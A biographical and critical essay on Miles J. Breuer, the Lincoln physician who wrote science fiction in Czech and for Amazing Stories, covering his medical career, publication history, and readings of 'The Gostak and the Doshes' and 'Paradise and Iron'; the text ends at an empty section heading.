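# Miles J. Breuer (1889–1945): Nebraska Physician and Early Science Fiction Writer

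## Medical training and practice in Nebraska

Miles J. Breuer (1889–1945) was a physician in Lincoln, Nebraska, who wrote science fiction in English and Czech. Historians of the genre remember him as the first newcomer to write regularly for *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction, and as one of its best-known contributors from 1927 to the early 1930s.

Breuer earned his living as a physician and wrote fiction in his spare time. The novelist Jack Williamson, who worked with him as a young man, recalled (in *Miles Breuer, Noble Amateur*) that Breuer had little time to write and made it "a very serious hobby." Breuer often signed his stories with his medical degree, as Steven H Silver notes in Black Gate's *Forgotten Authors* series, and several of his heroes are doctors. The state of his practice also strongly affected when he wrote and when he nearly stopped.

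### A doctor's son

Breuer's father was a model for his son's double career. Much of the family's history comes from *Miloslav (Miles) J. Breuer* (2023) by Jaroslav Olša, Jr., a Czech diplomat and science fiction editor. Olša writes that the father, Karel Hugo Breuer (Charles in English), reached America at the age of ten, after his parents lost nearly everything they owned in floods at Malešov in Bohemia. The family rolled cigars in New York and then farmed near New Prague, Minnesota, midway between a Czech settlement and a German one. Karel learned English and German at school and read Czech in his father's library. He left school at sixteen because, he later wrote, the teacher had nothing left to teach him.

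In 1885 he read that August Geringer, the leading Czech-American publisher, was looking for an editor in Chicago, and he got the job. He selected news from the city's English and German papers and rewrote it for *Svornost*, Geringer's Czech daily. He also translated several popular novels for the firm. After two years, he and his wife Barbora decided that Czech journalism in America had no future, and he quit. Their son Miloslav Jan, or Miles John, was born on 3 January 1889 in Pilsen, Chicago's Czech quarter.

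Charles then trained as a doctor but remained known for his literary work. The NEGenWeb Project's *Czechs in Literary Work*, a list of Nebraska Czechs who contributed to literature or newspapers, includes him as a physician.

Accounts differ on where the family lived after this point. According to Black Gate, they moved to Crete, Nebraska, when Miles was four so that his father could attend medical school. That can't be quite right, since the school was Creighton University in Omaha, roughly seventy miles away. In a 2025 interview with Science Fiction Ruminations, Olša said that the family moved often and that Breuer attended many schools in Texas and Nebraska. Olša has done the most archival work on Breuer, so his account is safer. It is also consistent with Breuer having lived in Crete, a town with a large Czech community, where he finished high school. The accounts still disagree on how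 much of his childhood he spent there.

His qualifications are more certain. According to *Miles J. Breuer*, an entry in the Lincoln library database Nebraska Authors, he graduated from Crete High School in 1906, earned a master's degree at the University of Texas in 1911 and received his M.D. from the University of Chicago in 1915. Other biographies say the M.D. came from Rush Medical College. Both are correct, because Rush was then part of the university. At Texas he also edited the literary monthly and published his early stories in it.

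### Base Hospital No. 49

Breuer had been a doctor for about two years when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. He joined the Army Medical Corps and reached the rank of first lieutenant. According to History Nebraska's finding aid *Miles John Breuer, 1889-1945*, he served at Base Hospital No. 49 at Allerey, in eastern France.

The army grew from about 200,000 soldiers to 2 million in a year and a half without a medical system to match, so it relied on hospitals that volunteers built and staffed. History Nebraska's *Nebraska's WWI Hospital in France* explains that the University of Nebraska's medical college supplied the staff of Base Hospital No. 49, which people called Nebraska's hospital. Breuer had trained in Chicago, but as a doctor practicing in Nebraska he was an obvious recruit. Nebraska Genealogy's *Base Hospital 49* includes the account of a visitor who came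 in December 1918 and found a village of perhaps 400 people, about 150 miles southeast of Paris, with a large American hospital center on the plain beside it.

Breuer could have spent at most thirteen months abroad with his hospital unit, although short biographies usually credit him with twenty months in France. *From the archives* (Schleicher, 2018) dates the unit's organization to September 1917, its mobilization to March 1918 and its voyage home to April 1919. The unit demobilized at Camp Dodge, Iowa, on 7 May 1919, almost exactly twenty months after it was organized. Most likely, the figure covers his whole time with the unit and somebody later attached "in France" to it.

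The maps he kept from the war, now in the state archive, give little support to the other possibility, that he went over earlier with other troops. Three show the hospital center at Allerey. Another shows Toul, well to the north, and carries the name of the Second Army, which the Americans formed only in the fall of 1918, long after Base Hospital No. 49 had mobilized.

### The Lincoln practice

After the war, Breuer worked in Lincoln with his father and his brother Roland. Black Gate dates his start there to his return from France, but according to other accounts he joined in 1915, straight from medical school, and returned in 1919. Nebraska Authors places the family practice in Crete, but the same entry calls him a prominent physician in Lincoln. There is little reason to doubt Olša and History Nebraska, which both place his work in Lincoln.

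Breuer was an internist, a doctor who treats adults without surgery, and he specialized in tuberculosis at Lincoln General Hospital. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and for nearly all of his career no drug could cure it. Streptomycin, the first effective drug, reached patients only in the mid-1940s. Until then, specialists could detect the disease early by examining sputum under a microscope and taking chest X-rays. They could then follow its course, order rest and good food, and sometimes collapse the infected lung to give it a chance to heal.

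Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that the Breuers were keen users of new technology, with their own advanced laboratory and an X-ray machine within a few years of its invention. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, when Miles was six. If Olša's "few years" is literal, Miles's father bought the machine while Miles was still at school, and Miles grew up around it.

The laboratory also made vaccines, which was less unusual for a private practice then than it may sound now. Doctors of the 1910s and 1920s often grew bacteria from a patient's own infection, killed them, and injected them back into the patient to try to stimulate the body's defenses. Olša doesn't specify what the Breuers made, but he probably means vaccines of this kind, which a small laboratory could have produced.

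After the war, Breuer contributed frequent medical articles to Czech-language newspapers and wrote a monthly health column for the country's largest Czech-language farm monthly. Its readers might live far from any doctor, let alone one who spoke Czech. The column must have been good training for explaining invented science to readers, as he would soon do in his science fiction. He was also publishing fiction in Czech at the time.

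Breuer wrote a handbook for other doctors, *Index of Physiotherapeutic Technic* (1925). "Physiotherapy" now mostly suggests exercises supervised by a physical therapist, but in the 1920s it covered treatment by any physical agent, including heat lamps, ultraviolet light, baths, massage, and diathermy, which warms deep tissue with a high-frequency electric current. Some of these treatments bore directly on Breuer's specialty, since doctors then treated certain forms of tuberculosis with sunlight and ultraviolet lamps.

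The book catalogs methods of this kind. It has 93 illustrated pages, and its length and title suggest a quick reference for daily practice rather than a treatise. The American College of Radiology and Physiotherapy, in Omaha, published it. X-rays and electrical treatment, an odd pair by modern standards, both used machines that a practice would want to own if it was forward-looking for its time, as the Breuers' plainly was.

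### Two places to publish

Outside medicine Breuer wrote for two sets of readers who had almost nothing to do with each other.

The Czech-American press was the older of the two, and consisted of newspapers, almanacs and monthlies that immigrants published in Czech for themselves and their children. By the end of the nineteenth century, Chicago had about 150,000 Czechs, by Olša's figure, and there were whole Czech villages in Iowa, Nebraska and Texas. These communities supported many periodicals but had few trained journalists, so even a farm boy like Charles Breuer could get a job as an editor. Editors welcomed any educated man who could write decent Czech, and did not much mind what he wrote about. Some periodicals were commercial, such as the yearly almanac *Amerikán Národní Kalendář* (*Amerikán* for short), which Geringer published in Chicago. Others belonged to societies, such as *Bratrský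 Věstník* ("Fraternal Herald"), a monthly for members of a Czech life insurance society in the Midwest, which printed several of Breuer's stories about mad scientists. Olša has at one point placed it in Nebraska, but the 1916 issues used for *Osudný paprsek a další povídky raného česko-amerického spisovatele* (2025), a collection of Breuer's Czech fiction, came from Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Miles was friendly with the editors of the Czech press, and Olša thinks those friendships were a large part of why he wrote in Czech at all.

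The newer outlet was the pulp magazine, a cheap fiction monthly named for the rough wood-pulp paper it was printed on. Pulps had been selling adventure and detective stories for years before Hugo Gernsback, a New York publisher of popular science magazines, launched *Amazing Stories* in April 1926 to publish what he called "scientifiction". He had hardly any writers at first, so he filled the first nine issues largely with reprints of Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Edgar Allan Poe, and with work by a few authors who had already appeared in his other magazine or in other pulps. Breuer was the first complete unknown he printed, in January 1927. Gernsback paid his amateurs "next to nothing", in Williamson's words. The low pay drove some writers elsewhere, but it would have mattered less to Breuer, who had a medical income. In 1928 Gernsback added *Amazing Stories Quarterly*, a larger companion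 that could fit whole novels. He lost control of both magazines early in 1929, but they continued under T. O'Conor Sloane, and Breuer kept selling to them. Unlike the almanacs, the pulps could also offer a national readership that cared specifically about science fiction and argued over it in the letter columns.

Neither of the two could support him. Breuer fitted his fiction around his patients, which worked as long as the practice had three doctors.

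### Alone in Lincoln, and the move to Los Angeles

In the 1930s, with his father and then his brother gone from the practice, Breuer had to run it alone. Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that Breuer was terribly overworked by the middle of the decade and repeatedly in the hospital with various illnesses. His marriage was also failing. After some two dozen notable stories in the few years from 1927, he published fewer than ten in the last decade of his life, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Breuer, Miles J*. He also had literary complaints about the magazines, but his illness and workload would have reduced his output in any case.

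In December 1942, Breuer had a nervous breakdown. Shortly afterward he left Nebraska to start again in Los Angeles, where he opened a new medical practice. He was still seeing patients in 1945, when he died on 14 October after a brief illness, aged fifty-six. He is buried in the Los Angeles National Cemetery, a burial ground for veterans.

The *Lincoln Evening Journal* printed Breuer's obituary on 16 October 1945. Williamson's memoir and the Publishers Weekly review of *The Man with the Strange Head and Other Early Science Fiction Stories*, the 2008 collection of Breuer's work, both give 1947 as the year of his death.

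## From Czech periodicals to Amazing Stories

Breuer had been publishing fiction for almost twenty years when Gernsback first printed one of his stories. Readers of *Amazing Stories* had no way of knowing this, because his earlier stories had appeared in a student magazine, in minor American periodicals and in Czech. Historians of science fiction knew of hardly any of them until Olša began searching in 2019.

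### The fiction before 1927

The earliest piece of Breuer's writing Olša has found is a letter in Czech, published when Breuer was in first grade. Olša could find only three short poems, all in English, from the years between that letter and university. At Texas, Breuer published more than a dozen stories and even more poems in the *University of Texas Magazine*, the literary monthly he also edited. Olša considers many of them weak, but a good number were already genre stories, often horror.

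In 1909 Breuer also published "The Adventures of the Bronze Mahadeva" in *10 Story Book*, an early pulp. SF Encyclopedia treats it as his first work of genre interest. The encyclopedia credits him with at least a dozen stories over the next two decades, half of them science fiction, and a dozen in Czech. The outlets Olša has traced include a medical journal, *The American Journal of Clinical Medicine*.

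Until the mid-1910s Breuer published almost entirely in English. His known Czech fiction becomes more frequent in 1916, the year after he finished medical school. The timing probably reflects his return to Nebraska, where his father was well known among Czech readers. Nobody has shown that he preferred to draft in one language and translate into the other, and Olša, who looked for a pattern, found no clear one.

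"Člověk bez hladu" ("The Man Without an Appetite"), which *Bratrský Věstník* ran in 1916, shows the kind of story Breuer was writing for Czech readers. The narrator is a young doctor who has just opened an office in Czech Chicago. A friend's wife tells him that her husband, a brilliant chemist named Volný, has stopped eating but looks healthy. The narrator and Volný sail to the Gulf of Mexico to look for a substitute for ipecac, a plant drug made scarce by the war in Europe. The ship's captain turns out to be a disguised American playboy who once lost Volný's wife to him. The captain arranges for the expedition's food to wash out to sea, strands Volný on an island that nobody else can find, and goes mad.

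A psychologist recovers the position by hypnotizing the captain inside a mock island, with sand on the floor and sea painted on the walls, until the captain writes down the coordinates and puts them in a bottle. When the rescuers arrive, Volný is healthy and his rations are untouched. He explains that he spent twelve years making a substance that joins the hemoglobin in his blood and works like chlorophyll, using sunlight to build food from air and water. This wouldn't work, because human skin catches far too little light to power a human body. According to Black Gate, the story was not published in English until 1963.

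### "The Stone Cat," 1909 to 1927

Breuer reused ideas he thought were good, sometimes decades later. At least a dozen of his magazine stories, including "Paradise and Iron," had already appeared elsewhere in English, Czech or both. The best example is "The Stone Cat," which exists in three versions. He first published it in English in 1909, when he was twenty. In 1916 he translated it into Czech, with what Olša describes as slight revisions for a Czech-American audience. The third version appeared in *Amazing Stories* in September 1927.

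The 1916 and 1927 versions have much the same plot. A scientist with a beautiful daughter and a fine collection of sculpture invents a liquid that turns flesh to something like stone. A visitor notices a very lifelike statue of a frightened cat. Soon afterward the daughter's suitor vanishes, and a new statue of a seated young man with his chin in his hand arrives. A detective compares its face with a photograph of the missing man, and the scientist ends up in his own vat.

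| | *Bratrský Věstník*, 1916 | *Amazing Stories*, 1927 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | Dr. Blažek, a Czech patriot | Dr. Fleckinger |
| Daughter | Vlasta | Lila |
| Missing suitor | Dr. Koenig, a German physician | Brian, a lawyer |
| Detective | Kašpar, posing as a servant | Richard, the narrator's nephew, posing as a French laboratory assistant |
| Reason for the murder | Koenig is a German, has opposed Blažek at a medical meeting, and would take Vlasta away | "a monomania" about suitors |

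Breuer opens the Czech version by promising a tale about a hard Czech head, set this time in a huge modern city instead of a village. Blažek's money comes from land his father sold in west Chicago. He collects the work of Czech painters and sculptors and owns few German pieces. He once paid a large sum for a statue, decided it looked like a victorious Germania, and broke it up with an axe. After Koenig disappears, Blažek admits he is almost relieved, because he could hardly bear to give his only daughter to a German.

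In 1916, many Czech Americans were campaigning for Czech independence from Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, and Blažek's dislike of Germans would have been familiar to subscribers. Yet Breuer made the patriot the murderer and the German frank and friendly. If Olša is right about the revisions, most of this Czech material was new in 1916, though the suitor may have been German from the start.

None of this remained by 1927. Richard finds no real motive and concludes that the doctor is insane on the subject. Fleckinger has merely inherited money, and his collection no longer has a nationality. One odd trace survives in Richard's remark that everybody wrongly took the doctor for a German.

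Breuer improved the detective work in the English version. In the Czech version, Kašpar gets his first lead by hypnotizing a maid, and he mentions only near the end that a neighbor's child burst into tears at the sight of the cat. In *Amazing Stories*, the housekeeper's three-year-old sees the statue in the opening scene and has to be carried out crying about her "kitty," so an alert reader can solve the mystery early. Breuer also changed the frog experiment. Kašpar brings two frogs and a sparrow to demonstrate the liquid, then throws them away because the doctor's own fate has already shown its effect. Richard carries out the experiment on a frog, according to *Amazing Histories, September 1927* (2018), part of an issue-by-issue retrospective on the modern *Amazing Stories* website. A demonstration suited a magazine that promoted itself on its science, and the editor's introduction compared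 the process to petrified forests.

The retrospective describes the central image as effective but not very original, which seems fair. Scene by scene, the 1927 magazine text stays close to the Czech, at least as far as the photograph on the stairs, although Olša calls it very different from the other two texts. It has a better puzzle but a duller villain.

### "The Man with the Strange Head"

Breuer's first sale to Gernsback was "The Man with the Strange Head," which appeared in the January 1927 *Amazing Stories*. The Czech version, "Muž se zvláštní hlavou," had come out only a few months earlier, in the *Amerikán* for 1927, published in 1926. SF Encyclopedia describes the English version as Breuer's own translation. Given the short gap, he probably had the English text ready before the Czech one was published.

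Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, January 1927* summarizes the plot. A doctor receives a letter from Josiah Anstruther, who offers to pay for unspecified medical help. Another guest at Anstruther's hotel complains that Anstruther paces his room mechanically, day after day. Nobody answers the door, which Anstruther has had reinforced with steel. The doctor rigs up a periscope and sees him walking in circles with his head hanging on his chest. Anstruther gradually slows, topples sideways, and keeps moving for a while on the floor.

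The post-mortem reveals that Anstruther was a frail man, rich from radium investments, who had paid a French inventor to build him a mechanical body, apparently powered by radium. He used its strength to fight off an armed robber, but the robber's bullets damaged the machine and eventually killed him. It seems the machine had been pacing the hotel room with Anstruther dead or dying inside it.

The editor's introduction praised Breuer for hiding what the story was about until the end. He had already used this structure in "Člověk bez hladu", in which a puzzled medical man watches an acquaintance behave impossibly and learns the cause last. SF Encyclopedia calls the doctor in "The Man with the Strange Head" the first of Breuer's physician protagonists. If narrators count, Breuer had been using them for at least ten years. "Člověk bez hladu" has a physician narrator, and the detective who narrates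 the Czech "Stone Cat" is a doctor who gave up medicine.

### Was he the first new author?

Breuer was not the first author to publish original fiction in Gernsback's *Amazing Stories*, because G. Peyton Wertenbaker's original story "The Coming of the Ice" ran there in June 1926. Book and Mortar's *Dreaming of Autonomous Vehicles*, a bookseller's listing for Olša's 2025 book on Breuer, calls him the first to do so in 1927. If the claim covers only that year, it is still doubtful, because A. Hyatt Verrill also had a new story in the January issue.

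Neither Wertenbaker nor Verrill was a newcomer. Gernsback had already reprinted a Wertenbaker story in his first issue, and Verrill was a well-established author. But Breuer may not have been the magazine's first unknown writer. A letter in the January issue of Amazing Stories discusses "Blasphemers' Plateau" by Alexander Snyder, who had appeared in the magazine the previous October and seems to have been just as obscure.

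Olša makes the narrower claim that Breuer was the first *new* writer to contribute regularly, and this holds up well. Snyder never became a regular contributor. Breuer had three stories in *Amazing Stories* in 1927 and two more in 1928, counting one in the *Quarterly*. This was a modest rate, and his most productive years came later. "New" can only mean new to the science fiction magazines.

### Gernsback's magazine and Sloane's

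Gernsback discovered Breuer but published only seven of his stories before losing *Amazing Stories* and the *Quarterly* in 1929. Under their new owners, the two magazines printed about three times as many, including "The Gostak and the Doshes" and both of Breuer's novels, though accounts of Breuer usually pair him with Gernsback.

After that, T. O'Conor Sloane was the editor who mattered most to Breuer. According to Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, May 1929*, Sloane used his first editorial to play down the change of management and reassure readers by listing the writers they could still expect. Breuer was second on the list, after David H. Keller, another physician. Sloane was not editor-in-chief at first; the Summer 1929 *Quarterly* gave Arthur H. Lynch that title and named Sloane as an associate.

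Gernsback, meanwhile, started again with *Science Wonder Stories*. In the first issue, dated June 1929, he boasted in his editorial that the best of his old authors were still with him. This was only partly true of Breuer. Gernsback's new company published his "The Girl from Mars," "The Fitzgerald Contraction" and "The Time Valve" within nine months, but Breuer sold most of his work to Sloane. He also sold two stories to *Astounding*, a newer rival. In 1930, his busiest year, the competing magazines published eight of his pieces, including a novel. Olša ranks him among the five most important writers in *Amazing Stories* between 1928 and 1931.

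### Letters and a manifesto

Breuer also argued about science fiction in public. The readers' column, "Discussions," first appeared in the same issue as "The Man with the Strange Head." Amazing Stories notes that in that first column, one reader attacked the science of H. G. Wells's *The Island of Dr. Moreau* at such length that the editor printed only a summary. Another reader wrote to a fictional character to ask for the plans of his ark. By September, a reader was asking for less science and more action, and the editor replied that most correspondents disagreed.

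Bibliographers list ten letters from Breuer to *Amazing Stories* between 1927 and 1931 and one to *Wonder Stories*. Olša puts his contributions to the letter column at more than a dozen. Breuer used the letters mostly to criticize other authors, usually for getting their science wrong, but he also wanted science fiction to meet modern literary standards. Around 1930 he warned writers against "a wild, incoherent hodge-podge of machinery."

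His fullest statement is "The Future of Scientifiction," a guest editorial in the Summer 1929 *Quarterly*. Olša considers it one of the three most important manifestos of the early genre. It fills a single page, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Popular writing reflects whatever occupies people at the time. The ancients had war and oratory, the Middle Ages religion and chivalry, the age of exploration adventure, and recent fiction has industry, politics and finance.
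2. Stories about science are old, and Breuer mentions Cyrano de Bergerac's trip to the moon and *Frankenstein*. They found few readers because science stayed in the laboratory, and the average reader prefers what is familiar.
3. Science has now entered ordinary life. A grocery clerk rides in his Ford more luxuriously than Caesar ever did. More and more people also work with science, from heads of research institutes down to the man who repairs radios, and they pick up its way of thinking.
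4. A growing share of readers will therefore want science in their fiction, as earlier readers wanted chivalry or exploration.

He added that the form was still immature. He thought science and literary art fit together poorly and would take years, perhaps decades, to combine well, and that scientifiction writers knew this better than anyone.

The last step of Breuer's argument is weak because people do not always want to read about what fills their days. In the 1920s, for example, city workers bought pulp magazines about cowboys. Breuer himself remarked that the average man had stopped wondering at science. He could answer that the literature of the warrior and the explorer had also drawn on daily life, but he did not show that readers choose fiction for that reason.

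Gernsback made nearly the same case that summer. In an editorial quoted in Amazing Stories' *Wonder Histories, June 1929*, he argued that taste changes with each generation and that radio, television and X-rays had created a demand for stories with a scientific background. But the two men differed over the stories' purpose. Gernsback recommended his magazine to teachers and parents as educational and "clean," while Breuer hoped for a new fine art that would one day rank with drama and the novel.

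### Why he withdrew

By late 1937 that hope had turned to disappointment. In his essay "Comparisons in Science Fiction," Breuer complained that the genre magazines printed only "adolescent material under the misnomer of science fiction." He particularly disliked "super science," the fashion for ever larger inventions and space battles, and gave it as his reason for no longer writing for them. In the 1930s he also repeatedly insisted that technical progress had to go together with social progress. Olša sees this as a late loss of faith in technology, but the change was perhaps less sudden, since Breuer had written about machines taking over as early as 1924, in the first Czech version of "Paradise and Iron."

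Olša doubts that super science drove Breuer out and points instead to the illness and overwork of those years. The publication dates mostly support Olša. The magazines published four of Breuer's stories in 1932, one in 1933, none in 1934, three in 1935, and then one a year. The decline began several years before the essay, and perhaps slightly before the worst of the overwork. The *Quarterly*, his outlet for novels, also closed in 1934.

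Super science was not new. In his May 1929 editorial, which named Breuer among the regulars, Sloane also promised a sequel to E. E. Smith's *The Skylark of Space*, the model for much of what Breuer came to dislike. Amazing Stories recounts that one author, in the first issue of *Science Wonder Stories*, had a fleet of flying cars drag Saturn into the sun. Within months, Breuer sold Gernsback a story for that magazine.

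Breuer did not fully withdraw from the science fiction magazines, which published five more of his stories after the essay, the last in August 1942, although Olša thinks the late work is much weaker. He probably meant what he wrote about the magazines, but overwork and illness fit the record better as an explanation for his silence.

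## How the main stories work

### "The Gostak and the Doshes"

In "The Gostak and the Doshes" (1930), a physics teacher wanders into a country that goes to war over a sentence nobody can explain. Breuer seems to have written the story directly for *Amazing Stories*, and Olša found no earlier version in Czech or English. Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that it is probably Breuer's most mature story.

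The sentence is "The gostak distims the doshes." Its three main words are made up, but anyone who assumes it is English can work out a good deal from the grammar. There is one gostak and more than one dosh. The gostak does something to the doshes, so the doshes are distimmed by the gostak. If doshes are a kind of galloon, then the gostak distims some galloons. These inferences are valid, but a reader who makes them still doesn't know what is happening to the doshes.

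Breuer took the sentence from a passage that his epigraph credits to an "unknown writer." The epigraph cites two books that quote the passage: *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards's study of how words relate to things, and *Man and His Affairs* (1925), by the engineer Walter Polakov. SFF Remembrance's *Short Story Review* identifies the writer as Andrew Ingraham, a Massachusetts schoolmaster who published the passage in his *Swain School Lectures* in 1903. Ingraham ended it by remarking that people often draw conclusions from words that mean nothing to them.

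The narrator of Breuer's story gets to the other country through a conversation. His colleague Woleshensky, a mathematical physicist, tells him that he can enter another dimension just by looking at things differently. When you walk through a garden at night, the moon seems to float from tree to tree, but with some effort you can see the moon as still and the trees as moving. The magazine also printed a drawing of stacked cubes that can be seen from above or below. Nothing in the drawing moves when the view changes, yet Woleshensky insists that the viewer has "gone somewhere."

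He then applies this to space and time. People move freely along three coordinates, x, y and z, but not along the fourth, t, because living things depend on chemical reactions that run only one way in time. Woleshensky proposes to make the reactions run along z instead, which would allow free movement along x, y and t. This requires no machinery, only that the narrator walk down a sloping path between two rows of poplars while imagining that it goes up.

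He comes out on an older-looking campus in a world with ten-cent stores, dentists' signs and life insurance. Professor Vibens, the local mathematical physicist, takes him in and later finds him a teaching job. Vibens also tells him that this world is on the z dimension and that he must have come from t. Woleshensky had told him the reverse; each physicist gives the ordinary label to his own world.

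When the slogan comes over the radio, Vibens's son John jumps up and shouts his agreement, and the narrator remembers two students fighting over the same words that afternoon. According to the newspapers, a Senator Harob first used the phrase in a speech, and it has since spread across the country. The next morning the narrator asks John what a gostak is. John replies that it is the distimmer of the doshes, and that distimming is something only the gostak can do. The narrator suggests that doshes must be whatever the gostak distims, and John slaps him on the back for understanding so quickly. John's inferences follow from the grammar of the slogan, and he is satisfied with them.

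In the privacy of his office, Vibens admits that the slogan means nothing to him, but he warns the narrator not to say so in public. He adds, "It's making people do things, is it not?" That evening the narrator goes to a church lecture that is supposed to explain everything. The speaker only repeats the slogan and asks the audience how they would feel without it, and after two hours the narrator walks out.

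The war grows out of small incidents. A foreign port turns away a ship flying the slogan but no national flag. A crowd in another country attacks an evangelist preaching about the distimmed doshes. Then a merchant captain, whose officers have quarreled with port officials over the gostak, sails without clearing customs. When a cruiser orders him back, he answers with the slogan, and the cruiser sinks his ship. His country declares war the same day.

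Breuer describes the home front in detail, including women volunteers making bandages, the lack of white bread, sugar rationing and a church converted into a hospital. He had served at a military hospital in France, and the narrator's visit to the wards is the grimmest passage in the story. A mangled soldier hears someone say the slogan, straightens up and sticks out his chest. John goes missing in action. The narrator is drafted but refuses to serve, and a court-martial sentences him to be shot.

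### The way home

As the guards lead him out, the narrator reasons that if natural laws look different to different observers, the meaning of the slogan might too. He tries to see it as the crowd does, and it begins to seem less silly. He can understand how someone might fight for it, and he almost feels like telling the guards so. Then he realizes that they are taking him up the same poplar path. He shuts his eyes and insists to himself that the path goes down, and when he opens them he is at home.

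Strictly speaking, he escapes by changing his mind about the slope, not about the gostak. But he remembers the slope only after he has softened toward the slogan, which is awkward for the satire. Until then Breuer has presented him as the one sane man in a country of fools. If the slogan's meaning depends on a person's point of view, the soldiers were not fools, and his contempt for them only reflected his own.

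The scene better fits a harsher interpretation, in which the satire extends to the narrator by the end. He has learned nothing new about gostaks since his trial. The only change is that he is about to be shot, and he says that "Necessity manages much." A trained physicist, proud of his self-control, talks himself most of the way into a meaningless belief within minutes because he badly needs to. He had done something similar at the start, when he couldn't follow Woleshensky's lecture and asked to be shown anyway. He even notices the likeness, since making the moon ride the treetops now sounds as silly to him as the gostak.

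At the end, Woleshensky suggests that the narrator may have seen our own world and our own selves cut by a different set of coordinates, just as a cone looks different when you slice it in another direction.

Very little of this is real physics. In relativity, a change of coordinates gives the same events new numbers, and nobody goes anywhere. Observers in relative motion do disagree about how to divide space from time, but none of them can exchange t for z. Time enters the equations with the opposite sign from the three directions of space. For any two events, all observers agree on the quantity

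$$s^2 = c^2t^2 - x^2 - y^2 - z^2$$

where c is the speed of light and the other letters stand for the separations between the events. Nor do chemical reactions run one way because of how anyone labels the axes. They do so because disorder tends to increase.

The narrator also gets relativity backward in his last argument. The theory requires the laws of physics to take the same form for every observer, as Woleshensky more or less explains on the first page. So Breuer probably knew he was using it as an analogy for points of view, and he may also have enjoyed letting a desperate man get it wrong.

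### Language, war or newspapers?

Critics have disagreed about what the slogan stands for. Donald Wollheim, who reprinted the story in 1949, took it to be about semantics, the study of meaning. This reading has the most support in the text, starting with the epigraph. Ogden and Richards distinguished between using words to refer to things and using them to express or stir up feelings, and the slogan does only the second. Breuer also contrasts the slogan with the formula for gravity. The narrator, preparing a class on gravity while the radio is on, notes with relief that the formula is the same in both worlds, down to the letters. Only the discoverer's name has changed, from Newton to Pasvieux. Like the slogan, the formula relates several terms, but anyone can tie its letters to masses and distances and check it.

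The SFF Remembrance reviewer agrees that the story is about language but emphasizes the war more, finding an "unmistakable anti-war slant." The reviewer connects this slant to America's part in the First World War and calls the court-martial an exaggerated version of what happened to people who opposed that war. The exaggeration is slight, since American courts-martial sentenced seventeen conscientious objectors to death during the war, although the army executed none of them.

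But the narrator is not a pacifist. The court sentences him to death because he admits that he has no objection to fighting itself and only jeers at the cause. It would have understood a religious objection and sent him to jail instead. When he looks for precedents in his own world, he thinks of a dynastic civil war and the Crusades, and then of a cigarette slogan. Breuer clearly hated what war does to people, but he was criticizing something that also happens in peacetime.

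Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that the story shows how fake news and media manipulation can change a society for the worse and even start a war. He is right that the media spread the slogan. Radio and newspapers carry it everywhere within days, and editorials call for war. But the term "fake news" fits less well, because a sentence about gostaks cannot be true or false. No fact-checker could refute it, which makes the story more disturbing than one about lies would be. The papers' reports of sunken ships and dead soldiers seem to be accurate. Breuer also doesn't show anyone manipulating the public on purpose. Senator Harob never appears, and he may believe everything he says.

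### "Paradise and Iron"

Breuer worried about machines well before he worried about slogans. His novel "Paradise and Iron" took him at least six years and three versions:

| Year | Title | Where it appeared | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1924 | "Vyšší tvor" (roughly, "The Higher Creature") | *Bratrský Věstník*, in three installments | The hero escapes |
| 1926 | "The Superior Race" | *Social Science*, a non-literary American periodical | The hero escapes |
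| 1930 | "Paradise and Iron" | *Amazing Stories Quarterly*, Summer | The hero fights the machines and wins |

*Breuer, Miles J.: Paradise and Iron* (Pulpmeister, 2020), a note to an e-book edition, outlines the novel. A well-meaning scientific genius founds a colony on a Caribbean island and dedicates it to the arts, while increasingly sophisticated machines take over the labor. A young visitor discovers that the machines rule the colony and, as Olša describes them, no longer care about human beings. SF Encyclopedia considers the novel an early warning, for American magazine science fiction, against trusting technology to produce a perfect society.

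The best-known machines are the driverless vehicles. Rogerson's column *Can we see for Miles?* (2025) describes a car built by a Texan millionaire and inventor. It has no steering wheel or gear lever. It avoids obstacles, makes whole journeys without a chauffeur, and supplies itself with fuel, oil and water. A later truck loads and unloads its own freight.

The car's ability to refuel itself matters more to the plot than its ability to steer itself. A car that can only steer itself still depends on someone to fill its tank. Once it can refuel too, and the truck can manage without dock workers, people have lost a form of control over the machines that they probably never realized they had. The colonists are free to paint and make music because their work is no longer needed.

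According to Olša, historians of the self-driving car often start with the 1930 novel, and his discovery of "Vyšší tvor" moves that starting point back to 1924. The story predates a famous 1925 demonstration in New York, in which the inventor Francis Houdina sent an empty car through traffic. An operator in a second car controlled Houdina's car by radio, whereas Breuer's car drives itself. It is harder to establish whether anyone imagined such a car before Breuer, and Rogerson says only that he was "possibly the first."

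Olša finds the 1930 version, which Breuer had heavily rewritten and expanded, by far the best to read. The novel took up 72 of the issue's 144 pages, going by the page numbers in Comic Book Plus' *Amazing Stories Quarterly v3 3* (1930), an index to the issue. The new ending probably owes something to the magazine, whose readers would have expected a fight after that many pages. The ending also softens the warning, because if the hero can beat the machines, a brave man can put the colony's mistake right. A hero who merely escapes leaves them in charge of the island, with no obvious reason to stay there.

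The later ending is closer to how the Czech novelist Ondřej Neff describes Breuer's fiction in his foreword to Olša's 2023 book. Neff sees amazement at technical progress, perhaps some resignation, and fear of the harm it may bring, but no real contempt for it. He sums up the fantastic fiction of the period as advice to develop civilization while taking care that it doesn't kill us. This seems right for the novel, but it fits the two earlier versions less well, because in them the only sensible response to the machines is to leave.

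Breuer's 1924 Czech-language story about artificial workers taking over brings to mind Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and was very popular in the United States during the 1920s. Olša doubts that Breuer could have been unaware of the play, but he has found no mention of Čapek or any other Czech writer in Breuer's work. Breuer also never used the word "robot," even after it had become common in *Amazing Stories*.

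Čapek's influence on Breuer is plausible but unproven. Čapek's robots are artificial people, made from a substance like living flesh, who wipe out nearly all of humanity, while Breuer's machines include cars and trucks. Both writers imagined people growing useless once they no longer had to work, but the English novelist Samuel Butler had already speculated in *Erewhon* in 1872 that machines might evolve and make people their servants. H. G. Wells is the only influence that Olša reports Breuer acknowledging.

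### "The Fitzgerald Contraction"

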